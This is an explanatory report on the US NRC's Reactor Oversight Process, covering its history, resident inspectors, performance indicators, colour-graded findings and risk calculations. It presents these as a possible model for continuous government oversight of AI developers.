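# The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process and resident inspectors as a model for continuous oversight of AI developers

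## How US reactors are overseen after they are licensed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency created by Congress in 1974, oversees working nuclear power reactors through its Reactor Oversight Process (ROP). Under the ROP, which it has run since April 2000, the NRC inspects reactors, grades their safety and increases its oversight when a plant's performance declines. The assessments for 2025 covered 95 reactors, and the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that 90 of them reached the highest performance category.

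The NRC also licenses plants and writes the rules that govern them, and both jobs are separate from oversight. When it licenses a plant, it decides whether a company may build it and then run it. This can take years. Unit 1 at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania got its construction permit in June 1970 and its operating licence in July 1976 (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, 2026). The NRC's rules apply to many plants at once, and it writes them whether or not anyone is building. According to a letter to its chairman from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the agency had 27 rulemakings under way in September 2026. Oversight starts when a plant begins operating and continues for as long as it runs, usually decades.

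Nuclear plants need oversight even when their licences and the rules are sound, as the NRC learned in the 1990s at Millstone, a plant in Connecticut. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the case in *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), a report on badly run plants. The NRC had presumed that a plant was safe if it operated within its approved design and followed the regulations. In 1996 it discovered that Millstone had been operating outside its design for many years. Inspectors worked at the site every day but had not known how far the plant had departed from its design. The NRC's chairman said this was because the agency had stopped checking plants against their designs too early. The NRC then required every licensee (the company that holds a plant's licence) to certify that its plant still matched the approved design.

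### How a core comes to harm, and how engineers estimate the risk

Uranium fuel needs a constant supply of cooling water. It keeps giving off heat after the operators stop the chain reaction, so pumps are still needed when the reactor is off. Most cooling systems run on electricity, and plants keep diesel generators in case the main supply fails. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk* describes three barriers between the fuel and the public: the sealed metal tubes around the fuel, the steel reactor vessel with its piping, and a containment building of concrete and steel up to several feet thick.

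A serious accident therefore takes several failures in a row. Something upsets the plant, such as a broken pipe or a loss of grid power. Then the backup systems fail to keep the fuel covered with water. "Core damage" means that the fuel has deteriorated so far that its radioactive material could significantly affect public health if it escaped. The material can escape only if the remaining barriers also fail.

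Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely such chains are. They list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each occurs. For each event, they draw a tree whose branches show every backup system working or failing. They calculate each system's chance of failure from the failure rates of its valves, pumps and power supplies, and from the likelihood of human error. To get the frequency of one path to core damage, they multiply the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities of the failures along that path. The sum over all the paths is the core damage frequency, which the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* treats as the first measure of a plant's risk.

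Lochbaum (2016), in *PRA Nuclear Power Safety*, works through a small example. Dave Lochbaum was for years the nuclear safety specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group and frequent critic of the NRC. In his example a reactor loses its normal feedwater, and five other pumping systems could each make up the loss. Their chances of failing are 0.95, 0.26, 0.12, 0.32 and 0.28 (he inflated the figures to make them easier to read). The core comes to harm only if all five fail:

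0.95 × 0.26 × 0.12 × 0.32 × 0.28 ≈ 0.0027

That is a chance of about 0.3 per cent each time the feedwater is lost. If feedwater is lost once in twenty years on average, or 0.05 times a year, these losses add 0.05 × 0.0027 to the core damage frequency, which is about 0.00013 a year, or roughly one chance in 7,500 each year.

If the third system is taken out of service, its chance of failing rises from 0.12 to 1, and the yearly figure goes up about eightfold. If the second system weakens and its chance of failing rises from 0.26 to 0.35, the yearly figure goes up by about a third. An inspector might describe both faults in similar words, but the first adds far more risk. The ROP uses this kind of comparison to grade what inspectors find. The calculation goes wrong if one cause, such as a flood, can disable several pumps at once, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*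 notes that analysts pay particular attention to such shared failures.

Real core damage frequencies are much lower than the one in Lochbaum's illustration. Estimates the NRC gathered for 61 US reactors ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. At the median rate, a fleet of 95 reactors would have about one damaged core every two centuries.

Counting actual accidents gives a higher figure. When the NRC calculated the rate, US reactors of the current type had suffered one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, or about 3 in 10,000 a year, six times the median from the plant models. The NRC considers such counts too coarse to regulate by, since they treat all plants as identical and ignore the improvements that followed past accidents. A single accident is also weak evidence. It is compatible with rates from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000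 a year, a range that includes the models' median, so the historical record neither confirms nor refutes the models. A regulator therefore cannot wait for accidents to reveal which plants are badly run. It has to judge from smaller failures, which the NRC did poorly before 2000.

### Ratings and the Watch List

In its early years the NRC gave plants letter grades. *Reactor Oversight Process* (Lochbaum 2016) notes that the lowest grade, a C, meant acceptable performance. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the agency stationed inspectors at every plant and began a fuller review, the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). Every 12 to 24 months, NRC staff scored each plant in a few broad areas, which by the end of the program were operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. The scores ran from 1 to 3, and the worst score, a 3, also meant acceptable performance.

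A second procedure dealt with the plants that worried the agency most. From 1986, its senior managers met twice a year to review the evidence and decide which plants to put on a public Watch List. According to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2022), a listed plant usually faced a meeting with the commissioners and a shutdown of one to two years, at a cost of perhaps $250 million to $500 million. However, the heads of the NRC's regional offices could override the managers' decision, and regions treated similar plants very differently.

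GAO found that the NRC added plants to the list too late for it to be useful as a warning. In the 11 years to 1997, the list included 41 plants, or 37 per cent of the country's total, and two reactors at Browns Ferry in Alabama stayed on it for ten years. The NRC added the Salem plant in New Jersey only after its owner had shut it down for safety reasons. Cooper, in Nebraska, shut down in 1994 with many safety deficiencies and never appeared on the list. The consulting firm Arthur Andersen, which the NRC had hired to review the procedure, called it highly subjective and identified ten unlisted plants whose performance figures resembled those of listed ones.

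The NRC had plenty of information about these plants but responded poorly to it. Its inspectors wrote a report on each plant about every six weeks, and licensees sent in performance data every quarter. In 1993, workers at Millstone tried about 30 times over 74 days to fix a leak in a high-pressure steam line without stopping the reactor, and made it worse. NRC inspectors knew about the attempts, and the senior inspector at the site recommended a shutdown, but regional managers overruled him because they saw no regulatory basis for one. The NRC later fined the company $237,500, less than the cost of one idle day at a typical plant. In fiscal year 1996, its fines on all plants totaled $3.7 million, about the cost of idling a single plant for two weeks.

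The industry had the opposite complaint. In 1994 several utilities commissioned a study from the consultants Towers Perrin. According to a summary by Longstreth and colleagues, it found that inspectors often demanded things that the regulations did not require, and 41 per cent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests. The utilities stood to gain from these conclusions, but the NRC's own inspector general lent the complaint some support in 1995, finding that inspectors did not clearly understand how to focus on the issues most important to safety.

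The NRC had never defined how serious a problem had to be to warrant a given response, so each region and manager decided. Some acted too late, while others pressed too hard over minor problems. This could explain both the leniency that GAO described and the harshness that the utilities resented.

### From a Senate hearing to a new system

By the summer of 1998 Congress was hearing both complaints. At a Senate hearing that July, the head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, recounted nearly twenty years of failed attempts at reform and asked for objective criteria. GAO testified the same month that the NRC needed to act more effectively on problem plants (*Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1998). Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it moved to regulation based on risk and results.

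That March, the NRC's staff had proposed replacing the old ratings with a system that would score each inspection finding, add up the scores and compare the totals with fixed thresholds. The commissioners disliked both the scoring and the plan to colour-code the results, although colours returned in the final design. The Nuclear Energy Institute had drafted a different scheme, which used measurable indicators with thresholds that divided performance into three bands. In the first, the utility dealt with its own problems; in the second, the regulator stepped in; and in the third, performance was unacceptable. At a four-day public workshop that autumn, regulators, industry and public-interest groups broadly agreed on the principles, and in January 1999 the staff sent the commissioners a full proposal.

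The NRC piloted the Reactor Oversight Process from 30 May to 27 November 1999 at eight sites, two in each of its four regions. An evaluation panel that included plant managers, an Illinois state agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists reviewed the results. The commissioners approved the process on 28 March 2000, and it began at every plant on 2 April.

According to the NRC, the bands in the industry's draft became the columns of the table that now determines the agency's responses. The ROP's central idea therefore came from the companies it regulates, which is a reason for suspicion, though Lochbaum's approval eases some of it. He had mocked the old ratings for years, but he called the ROP the second-best thing the NRC had done in four decades and "substantially less imperfect" than what came before. He liked that its quarterly grades could reveal a decline sooner than a review every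 two years, and that poor grades obliged the NRC to act.

### The seven cornerstones

The ROP sorts safety into seven areas, or cornerstones, which the NRC's *ROP Framework* groups under reactor safety, radiation safety and safeguards.

| Group | Cornerstone | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | Initiating events | Limit how often something upsets the plant, such as a sudden shutdown or a loss of outside power |
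| Reactor safety | Mitigating systems | Keep the backup systems available and reliable |
| Reactor safety | Barrier integrity | Keep the fuel tubes, the reactor's cooling circuit and the containment building sound |
| Reactor safety | Emergency preparedness | Make sure that the plant's emergency plan would work |
| Radiation safety | Public radiation safety | Protect the public from radioactive releases in routine operation |
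| Radiation safety | Occupational radiation safety | Protect workers from exposure |
| Safeguards | Security | Protect the plant against sabotage and the theft of nuclear material |

The first four cornerstones follow the order of an accident, from the event that starts it to the evacuation plan needed if everything else fails. No cornerstone covers management or workplace culture. The designers reasoned that if a plant's staff were afraid to report problems, the effects would eventually show up in worse performance figures or in inspection findings. That is a substantial assumption, given that GAO had named weak management as a main cause of decline at all three plants it studied.

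Each quarter the licensee reports performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Resident inspectors, who are NRC employees with a permanent office at the plant, and visiting specialists carry out the baseline inspection, the minimum that every plant receives however well it performs. They check the licensee's figures and examine whatever the figures do not cover. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, changes the NRC voted for in March 2026, together with others made or proposed since 2025, cut the hours of baseline inspection by 38 per cent. The NRC grades every indicator and inspection finding green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing seriousness, and enters the colours in the Action Matrix, a published table with five columns. A plant with nothing worse than green gets only the baseline inspection.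 Worse colours bring supplemental inspections and then the attention of the agency's senior managers, and in the most serious cases the NRC can order the plant to shut down. The NRC posts most of the grades on its website but withholds the details on security.

Writers on AI policy look to this system because AI companies also keep changing what they run. Developers continuously retrain and modify their models and use them for their own research and software, often well before releasing them to the public. A single check before release can miss a risk that arises inside the company months earlier, or one that appears after the next change.

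## Resident inspectors: what government staff at a plant do

Every operating nuclear plant in the United States has at least two resident inspectors. The NRC's *Benchmarking*, a 2025 paper comparing them with similar staff at other agencies, counted 119 at 57 locations, about 4 per cent of the agency's workforce. The NRC's December 2022 count was higher, at about 150, because it included residents at fuel factories and at reactors under construction.

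### How the programme began

Until the late 1970s, NRC inspectors travelled to the plants from five regional offices. According to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), they spent about a quarter of their time on site and the rest preparing for inspections and evaluating them. They therefore judged a plant largely from the licensee's own records. In June 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began a two-year trial in which two inspectors were based near the plants and covered four sites between them. These inspectors spent more time on site and came to know the plants better.

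Ernst Volgenau, who ran the NRC's inspection office, then asked the commissioners to put inspectors at the plants full time. *NRC Inspection Alternatives* (Volgenau, 1977) compared five options by what each would require in fiscal year 1981.

| Option | Staff of the inspection office | Cost ($ million) | Hours on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling inspectors only | 925 | 43.1 | 175,000 |
| Inspectors living near clusters of plants | 1,098 | 51.3 | 220,000 |
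| Full-time inspectors at each plant | 1,147 | 55.4 | 375,000 |
| Inspectors at operating plants day and night | 1,410 | 66.9 | 825,000 |
| The same, plus one always in the control room | 1,784 | 80.5 | 1,320,000 |

Replacing travelling inspectors with full-time ones would more than double the hours on site for about 30 per cent more money. Round-the-clock presence would more than double the hours again, and each added hour would cost about $26, compared with about $61 for the first increase. Volgenau still advised against round-the-clock presence because he doubted that the extra hours would be useful. A full-time inspector could already attend every key event, and little of importance happened outside the main shift. He also thought it would be hard to find worthwhile work for a highly qualified person on the other shifts.

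Volgenau also wrote in his paper that "safety cannot be inspected into a plant," restating a principle that the NRC has kept. The licensee is responsible for running the plant safely, and the NRC makes sure that it does.

The commissioners approved full-time residents in June 1977, but the NRC struggled to move people to the sites. According to *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980), it planned to have 22 residents in place by the end of September 1978 but had eight. A year later it had 40. The accident at Three Mile Island led the NRC to expand the programme. Its staff asked for more residents because they had less confidence in licensees' safety performance than they wanted, and in July 1979 the commissioners agreed to put at least two at most sites. By 1981 every operating site had residents (Lochbaum, 2014, *NRC's First-line Nuclear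 Defenders*).

The minimum of two resident inspectors per site remains in place after the 2026 cut in inspection hours. King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, treated it as a fixed assumption when he proposed the cut in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. He left open whether the next generation of reactors will need resident inspectors at all.

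### A resident's day

The NRC procedure *Plant Status* (2026) has governed residents' daily rounds since July 2026. In the control room, the resident looks for equipment in an unexpected position, readings that do not fit what the plant is doing, and alarms. The resident talks to the operators when they are free and finds out which safety equipment is out of service. Several times a week, he or she also reads the operators' logs and checks that they match what the control panels show.

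Much of this work involves tracking small changes. For example, the licence limits how much cooling water may leak from the reactor's circuit without a known source. Residents track the leak rate long before it reaches the limit. They compare it with other signs of a leak, such as the humidity and radioactivity of the air in the containment building and the rate at which water collects in its drains. They should pay closer attention if the trend worsens, especially once the unexplained leak passes a tenth of a gallon a minute.

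Residents also attend the licensee's meetings, such as the daily planning meeting and the shift handover, to learn which jobs carry the most risk and are worth visiting. They then tour the plant, favouring areas that other inspections have missed. They look for corrosion, standing water, signs of tampering, and scaffolding that could interfere with safety equipment. If a worker seems too tired to do the job safely, they tell the plant's managers at once. They arrange with the licensee to see areas that open only when the reactor is shut down. They occasionally accompany an operator on rounds, because operators know about makeshift fixes that nobody has written down.

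Every licensee keeps a log of faults and repairs, and residents are supposed to screen each new entry. They look for parts that fail repeatedly and for worn parts that the licensee has decided to leave in service. They also compare the log with the faults they have found. If a resident keeps finding faults that the licensee's staff never recorded, the staff may be setting the threshold for recording a problem too high.

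The NRC separates this general watching from formal inspection. Once a single question takes more than about half an hour, the resident is supposed to switch to the inspection procedure for that subject. The NRC budgets 804 hours a year for general watching at a site with two reactors, or about 15 hours a week split among all its residents. Formal inspections include watching tests and repairs in person. Greher and colleagues describe how a resident follows a test of safety equipment from start to finish, checking that the instruments are properly calibrated, watching the test, seeing the equipment go back into service and verifying the calculations.

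Residents spend only part of their time inspecting. Between October 1978 and June 1979, they spent 53 per cent of their working time on inspection, about twice the share that travelling inspectors did. They spent another 16 per cent writing up results and 19 per cent mainly on requests from other NRC offices and calls with their supervisors. Some spent more than 15 per cent of their time fetching their mail, because the NRC sent it to post offices that were often 15 to 25 miles away. Residents still complained about paperwork in 2014, when they told the NRC's inspector general that ten hours of clerical help a week was too little.

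### One quarter at Seabrook

The NRC's *Seabrook Station* (2026) covers inspections from July to September 2026 at a New Hampshire plant that ran at or near full power throughout. Three resident inspectors, a senior reactor inspector and a health physicist (a specialist in radiation protection) carried out the inspections. They checked the entire system that cools equipment with seawater, walked through four areas to check fire protection, and watched the operators take their annual exams in a simulator.

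In mid-September the licensee took one of the plant's emergency diesel generators out of service for a week of planned work. During that week, the chance of losing all emergency power depended far more on the other generator. The inspectors checked that it was correctly set up and reviewed the licensee's precautions for the higher-risk period.

The quarter's three findings were all green. A package of radioactive material exceeded the radiation limit for transport. The licensee knew how pipes in an emergency cooling tower were corroding but did not act in time to stop the corrosion from going through them. A diesel generator kept for extreme events could not run reliably because pins in its wiring had degraded.

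Inspectors found only the generator fault. The NRC classed the other two as "self-revealed," meaning that they came to light without an inspector looking for them. That is a modest result for five people. The pipes are the more troubling case because residents look for corrosion on their tours. However, findings leave out some of what residents achieve. Residents do not have to record general watching in an inspection report, so if the licensee repairs a fault after a resident asks about it at a morning meeting, the fault may never appear in the public record. This makes the residents' contribution hard to measure.

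### Rights of access and limits of authority

NRC regulations give residents a place to work and the right to move around the plant. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the licensee must provide a private, rent-free office for the inspectors' exclusive use, with heating, lighting, cleaning and full access to the plant. The rule's text on FindLaw gives 250 square feet as a guide and allows the space to be in a trailer, which one licensee bought for $42,000 in the programme's early days. The rule also gives residents "immediate unfettered access," equal to that of regular plant employees, once they have shown identification and met the plant's security and radiation requirements. In practice, they can walk around without an escort, find documents for themselves and question whoever knows the answer.

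Their authority is much narrower. Residents can watch, ask questions, read records and report what they find, but they do not operate equipment or direct the people who do. During an emergency, NRC guidance tells them not to intrude on the operators' response. The utilities wanted this boundary too. In interviews for Greher and colleagues' report, utility employees said they might ask a resident how other plants had solved a problem but would not ask the resident to choose the solution.

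A resident cannot order a shutdown. That legal power belongs to the commissioners and the senior officials who act for them, so a resident who thinks a plant should stop, against the licensee's judgement, has to persuade his superiors. At Millstone in 1993 the senior inspector could not get his managers to agree, and the reactor kept running. In most cases the licensee's own operators decide whether to shut down, though the licence sometimes requires it. The licence lists the equipment that must be working and how long the reactor may run without each item. If a repair is not finished in time, the operators usually have to shut the reactor down. Residents check that the licensee meets these deadlines.

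### Residents and visiting specialists

When the programme was new, a committee of the House of Representatives doubted that one person could know enough to oversee a whole nuclear plant, and the NRC agreed. Residents are generalists, and specialists in subjects such as radiation protection, security and engineering visit from the regional offices. A specialist who inspects the same subject at many plants can judge them by the same standard. Some regional offices at first asked residents to complete all the routine inspections alone, but this proved extremely difficult.

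Residents and regional specialists pass work to each other. A resident who notices a leak of radioactive liquid can refer it to the region's radiation specialists, and one who is unsure about a corroded pipe can send specialists photographs of it. Regional supervisors also use the residents' reports of weak spots to decide where specialists should look. Under the 2026 changes, residents will take on a small share of the specialists' inspections.

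Residents have not always received the help they need. In a 2014 survey by the NRC's inspector general, reported by Lochbaum, only 52 per cent said they received timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions, and 20 per cent could not easily find the right person at headquarters to ask. Lochbaum, who had briefly taught at the NRC's training centre, also saw people assigned to the wrong type of reactor. One new recruit did very well in the course on boiling-water reactors, but the NRC then sent him to a plant with a pressurized-water reactor, the other main type.

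### Workers' concerns and the Palisades letter

Workers can take safety concerns, which the NRC calls allegations, directly to a resident. This is one reason the privacy of the office matters. While touring the plant, residents also ask workers whether they have concerns.

The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* counts allegations from current and former workers, contractors and anonymous sources, whether or not they went through a resident inspector. At Palisades, a Michigan plant that its owner, Holtec, is preparing to restart, the NRC received one each in 2022 and 2023, three in 2024, eight in 2025 and twelve in the first nine months of 2026. No other reactor site had as many in 2026. More allegations could mean that the plant has more problems, that it has more workers, or that workers are more willing to speak. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia had 29 in 2022, while they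 were still under construction, and two in the first nine months of 2026.

The NRC sent a team of three to Palisades after its baseline inspections and other sources suggested that some staff might be afraid to raise safety concerns. The team, which included a safety-culture specialist and a senior resident inspector, interviewed staff and read records between July and September 2026. *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), the NRC's letter to Holtec that October, reported that most staff felt free to speak. But it also reported a "chilled work environment", meaning that a group of employees is inhibited from reporting safety concerns, in two departments, supply chain and quality assurance. Quality assurance checks that work meets the required standard, so silence there could hide faults from the rest of the plant.

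The NRC also found that managers had missed chances to spot the problem in their own records, including the fault log and the employee concerns programme. Their efforts to fix it had not worked. But the inspectors found no violation of the NRC's rules, and the agency remained confident that the problem would not harm the restart. It requested, but did not order, that Holtec tell its workforce about the letter, have an independent organization evaluate the two departments and the rest of the site, and send a plan within 30 days.

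The NRC found this problem by talking to people. No equipment reading would have exposed it, and it falls outside the seven cornerstones. It is unclear from the letter how much of the first warning came from the residents, so they can be given only part of the credit.

### Recruiting and keeping residents

The job has been hard to fill from the start, mainly because people have to move for it. Many plants are far from cities, with few houses for sale and little choice of schools. In the first years, government payments did not cover the cost of moving, and inspectors lost an average of $5,000 and as much as $14,000. They and their families could not carpool with plant workers or attend the company's social events. In a small town where the utility was the main employer, this left them with few people to socialize with. Inspectors were also cut off from their NRC colleagues, and some faced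 attacks on their integrity in the local press.

In 1980 the NRC estimated that most new inspectors would need 18 to 24 months of training to become senior residents, even if they had already worked in the nuclear industry. Most senior residents came from the regional offices, so appointing them took experienced inspectors away from the travelling teams.

The NRC now pays residents on a special salary scale and offers bonuses for moving and for staying, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*. Other agencies have also struggled to fill similar jobs. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which keeps ten residents at five nuclear weapons sites, has had to advertise some posts several times. Several of its residents left at the end of their postings, usually because they did not want to move back to Washington. At the Department of Energy, most of the equivalent staff stay at one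 site for their whole career, yet the department has had to hire contractors to cover vacancies. The NRC limits residents to seven years at one plant, and the department's experience suggests that lifting this limit alone would not solve the shortage.

Competition for staff inside the NRC may also grow. A third of its employees are eligible to retire, twice the federal average, according to FEDweek's report on an inspector general's audit, and slow hiring leaves posts empty for longer. GAO's *Nuclear Power* reports that the agency expects many more applications to license advanced reactors, and reviewing them will also take engineers.

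### What physical presence supplies

Living near the plant lets a resident respond quickly. In one early case, a licensee called a resident at home when its reactor shut down automatically late at night. He went in, looked at what had happened and told headquarters there was no serious problem. In another case, a truck spilled material that people feared was radioactive, and a resident tested it and assured local officials that it was not. An inspector in a distant office with a live feed of plant data might have handled the first case, but someone had to be nearby to test the spill.

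Residents also hear things that nobody would put in a report. Consultants working on Greher and colleagues' study interviewed 62 employees of six utilities. Many said that if an inspector was personable and cared about the big safety issues, they would tell him more than he had asked. They also found it easier to settle small disputes face to face. An inspector who seems hostile will therefore hear less. However, Congress worried that an inspector on good terms with the staff would lose his objectivity.

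A resident who spends months at the same plant learns its equipment, its recent history and its managers' habits, and can judge whether a new fault is isolated or part of a pattern. But a resident can know how a plant runs without knowing whether it still matches its approved design, as the NRC learned at Millstone.

The evidence is weakest for deterrence, the idea that people take more care when an inspector may be watching. Residents can arrive unannounced at night or at weekends, which travelling inspectors seldom did. A majority of the utility employees interviewed thought a resident made plant staff more conscientious, but only about half of that majority thought this made the plant safer. A few feared that more attention to written detail would slow the work and discourage independent thinking enough to reduce safety. A large minority expected no change, because staff were already doing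 their best. These are opinions from the programme's first years, mostly from people with an interest in how the NRC regulated them. A better test would compare plants with and without residents, but every operating site has had them since 1981.

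## Performance indicators and colour-graded findings

A resident inspector's observation affects a plant's grade only if the NRC records it as an inspection finding and gives it a colour. The rest of the grade comes from performance indicators, which the licensee calculates itself. The NRC put both on one scale of risk, so that a white finding and a white indicator would be about equally worrying.

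### What licensees report

Licensees' quarterly reports include 16 public indicators, which cover every cornerstone except security.

| Cornerstone | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned shutdowns; unplanned changes in power; unplanned shutdowns with complications |
| Mitigating systems | Failures of safety systems to do their job; an index of performance for each of five backup systems, such as emergency power |
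| Barrier integrity | Radioactivity of the cooling water, which rises if the fuel tubes leak; leakage from the cooling circuit |
| Emergency preparedness | Performance in drills; staff participation in drills; readiness of emergency facilities and equipment |
| Public radiation safety | Lapses in controlling radioactive releases |
| Occupational radiation safety | Lapses in controlling workers' exposure |

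The counting rules come partly from the industry. An industry task force and NRC staff developed the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), which applied until a revised edition replaced it at the end of 2024. The rules still don't clearly cover some events. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, the agency and the industry discuss these cases at public meetings, and the NRC publishes each approved answer for all licensees to use.

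Licensees sent in the first performance indicator figures for every operating reactor on 21 April 2000, under NRC guidance that called the submission voluntary. The NRC reviews the figures each quarter and checks their accuracy during its baseline inspections. It uses fines much less than it did before 2000, but still reserves them for certain offences, including wilful misreporting.

### Counting unplanned shutdowns

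The easiest indicator to follow is the rate of unplanned shutdowns, which engineers call scrams. It includes the automatic ones and those that operators start by hand. Each shutdown upsets the plant and puts demands on the systems that cool the fuel. A reactor that runs for only half the year has fewer chances to shut down unexpectedly, so the formula divides by the hours in which the reactor was critical, meaning that it was sustaining a chain reaction:

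indicator = (unplanned shutdowns in the last four quarters ÷ critical hours in the same period) × 7,000

Seven thousand hours is about 80 per cent of a year, so the indicator is roughly the number of shutdowns in a year of normal operation. It turns white above 3.0, yellow above 6.0 and red above 25.0.

A reactor that ran for 7,900 hours and had four unplanned shutdowns has an indicator of 4 ÷ 7,900 × 7,000 = 3.5, which is white. With three shutdowns it would be 2.7, which is green. But if the reactor had run for only 6,500 hours, perhaps because of a long refuelling stop, the same three shutdowns would give 3.2, which is white. To reach red in 7,900 hours, the reactor would need 29 unplanned shutdowns, more than one every two weeks.

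The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the red threshold is so far from the white one because the agency set them in different ways. For the line between green and white, the Nuclear Energy Institute supplied the worst value each plant had recorded, and the NRC picked a round number that left about 95 per cent of plants in the green. For the higher lines, analysts took risk models of typical plants and increased the rate of shutdowns until the core damage frequency rose by 1 in 100,000 a year, the start of yellow, and by 1 in 10,000 a year, the start of red. Unlike a white indicator, which means that a plant is unusual, a yellow or red one therefore means that the plant has become measurably more dangerous.

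Several indicators have no red band, and some have no yellow one either. Unplanned changes in power and failures of safety systems go no higher than white because the NRC could not link them directly to a risk calculation. The two barrier indicators go no higher than yellow because a plant that exceeded the limits in its licence would have to shut down soon anyway.

Before the ROP began, NRC staff tested the reactor safety indicators on 17 reactors that the agency's senior managers had already rated. These ranged from superior performers to plants on the Watch List and included Millstone's three reactors. The indicators generally separated the best reactors from the worst but were less good at identifying the average ones. Some badly rated plants had design or other problems that no indicator measured. Power changes and safety system failures, the two indicators that can never go beyond white,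 agreed best with the managers' ratings.

A similar test of the indicator for radioactive releases used 11 plants with a poor reputation in that area and six with a good one. The indicator turned white for four of the plants with a poor reputation and none of those with a good one. The other seven plants with a poor reputation stayed green, so a green indicator is weak evidence that a plant is well run.

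### From a fault to a finding

In a finding, the NRC grades what the licensee did wrong to cause a fault, such as writing a poor maintenance procedure that led a pump to break, rather than the fault itself. The NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026) gives inspectors two tests. The licensee must have failed to meet a requirement or a standard, which can be one it set for itself, and the cause must have been something it could reasonably have foreseen and corrected, and should have prevented. An issue that passes both tests is a "performance deficiency". If the pump broke through no fault of the licensee, the failure gets no colour however much risk it added, and the NRC has to deal with it another way, such as by changing its rules.

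The effects of weak management can count as a performance deficiency, but weak management itself does not. The inspector may record it as a contributing cause under one of three headings that apply to all the cornerstones: human performance, finding and fixing problems, and a workplace where people feel free to raise concerns.

The inspector then decides whether the deficiency is more than minor. Minor deficiencies get no colour and do not affect the grade, but the licensee must still correct any breach of the rules. The commissioners approved new criteria for this step in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum of 25 March. King had proposed moving the criteria into the grading procedure for each cornerstone and adjusting the threshold, which he expected to make inspectors' decisions more consistent. The proposal drew a formal objection from within the staff, which the NRC has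 not published. The new criteria took effect on 18 May 2026, so it is not safe to compare the number of green findings before and after that date.

Inspectors can also drop an issue before they know whether the licensee broke a rule, if the rule or the plant's licence is ambiguous, the issue could not be worse than green, and settling it would take more effort than it is worth. A licensee's disagreement is not enough if the NRC thinks the rule is clear. Once headquarters staff have spent 16 hours helping with an inspection issue, managers are supposed to consider dropping it. Dropping such issues saves time on small matters, but the rule stays unclear unless the NRC clarifies it another way.

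### Grading a finding by the risk it added

For most faults in reactor equipment, the colour depends on how much the deficiency added to the core damage frequency. The method is the significance determination process, and the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) sets these bands:

| Colour | Added core damage frequency per year | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million | Very low |
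| White | More than 1 in a million, up to 1 in 100,000 | Low |
| Yellow | More than 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High |

A second set of limits, ten times stricter, covers increases in the frequency of large early releases, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate.

At the median plant, where the core damage frequency is about 1 in 20,000 a year, a finding is graded white once it adds 2 per cent to that risk and red once it triples it. Even after a red finding, the NRC considers that there may still be enough safety margin to prevent undue risk to the public.

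The NRC took the boundaries from its guide on permanent changes to a plant's licence. Under that guide, NRC staff may approve, after review, a change that raises the core damage frequency by between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year, but not a larger increase.

To grade a temporary fault, analysts multiply the increase in yearly risk by the fraction of a year that the fault lasted. Suppose a faulty pump raises the core damage frequency by 5 in 100,000 a year, and the pump is out of action for 30 days:

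0.00005 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.000004

That is about 4 in a million, so the finding is white.

The NRC justifies comparing a month-long fault with limits meant for permanent changes by treating the fault as a symptom of an underlying problem. It assumes that if the licensee does not fix that problem, similar faults will keep happening at the same rate, so it treats a pump that fails for 30 days this year as if the plant would lose a pump for 30 days every year. This assumption is reasonable for a bad maintenance procedure, but less so for a mistake that nobody is likely to repeat.

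The answer depends heavily on what the analyst assumes. Suppose inspectors find the same pump broken and know only that it passed a test 90 days earlier. It could have failed at any time since.

| When the pump failed | Days out of action | Added core damage frequency per year | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days before discovery | 5 | 0.7 in a million | Green |
| Halfway through the period | 45 | 6 in a million | White |
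| Just after the test | 90 | 12 in a million | Yellow |

The same negligence with the same pump can produce three different colours, depending on how long the pump could not work, including any time it was out of action for repair. The colour depends just as much on assumptions about what the operators could have done. In the 30-day example, if they could have restarted the pump by hand four times out of five, the added risk would fall to about a fifth, or 0.8 in a million, and the white finding would become green.

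### How a licensee can contest a colour

An inspector normally makes the first assessment. If the finding might be worse than green, a board of NRC managers usually checks that everyone agrees on what the licensee did wrong, and risk specialists work out the added risk. A review panel then sets a preliminary colour. If that colour is white or worse, the licensee can respond in writing or at a public meeting called a regulatory conference. In the pump example, it might present vibration readings that show the pump still worked a month after the test. The panel considers the response and issues a final colour, which may be less serious than the preliminary one. The licensee can appeal if it meets certain conditions.

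The indicators come out every three months, but the NRC aims to issue a finding's final colour within 255 days of identifying the problem, and a complex case may take longer. This delay weakens one of the main arguments for the ROP, that it would reveal a decline sooner than the old reviews.

The NRC has been trying to speed up the process since at least 2005, when it blamed delays on complex issues and a lack of the tools and expertise to evaluate them. In 2018 it introduced the board of managers and told its staff to rely on the best information available at the time. If a licensee cannot produce more evidence within a reasonable period, the panel can now decide without it.

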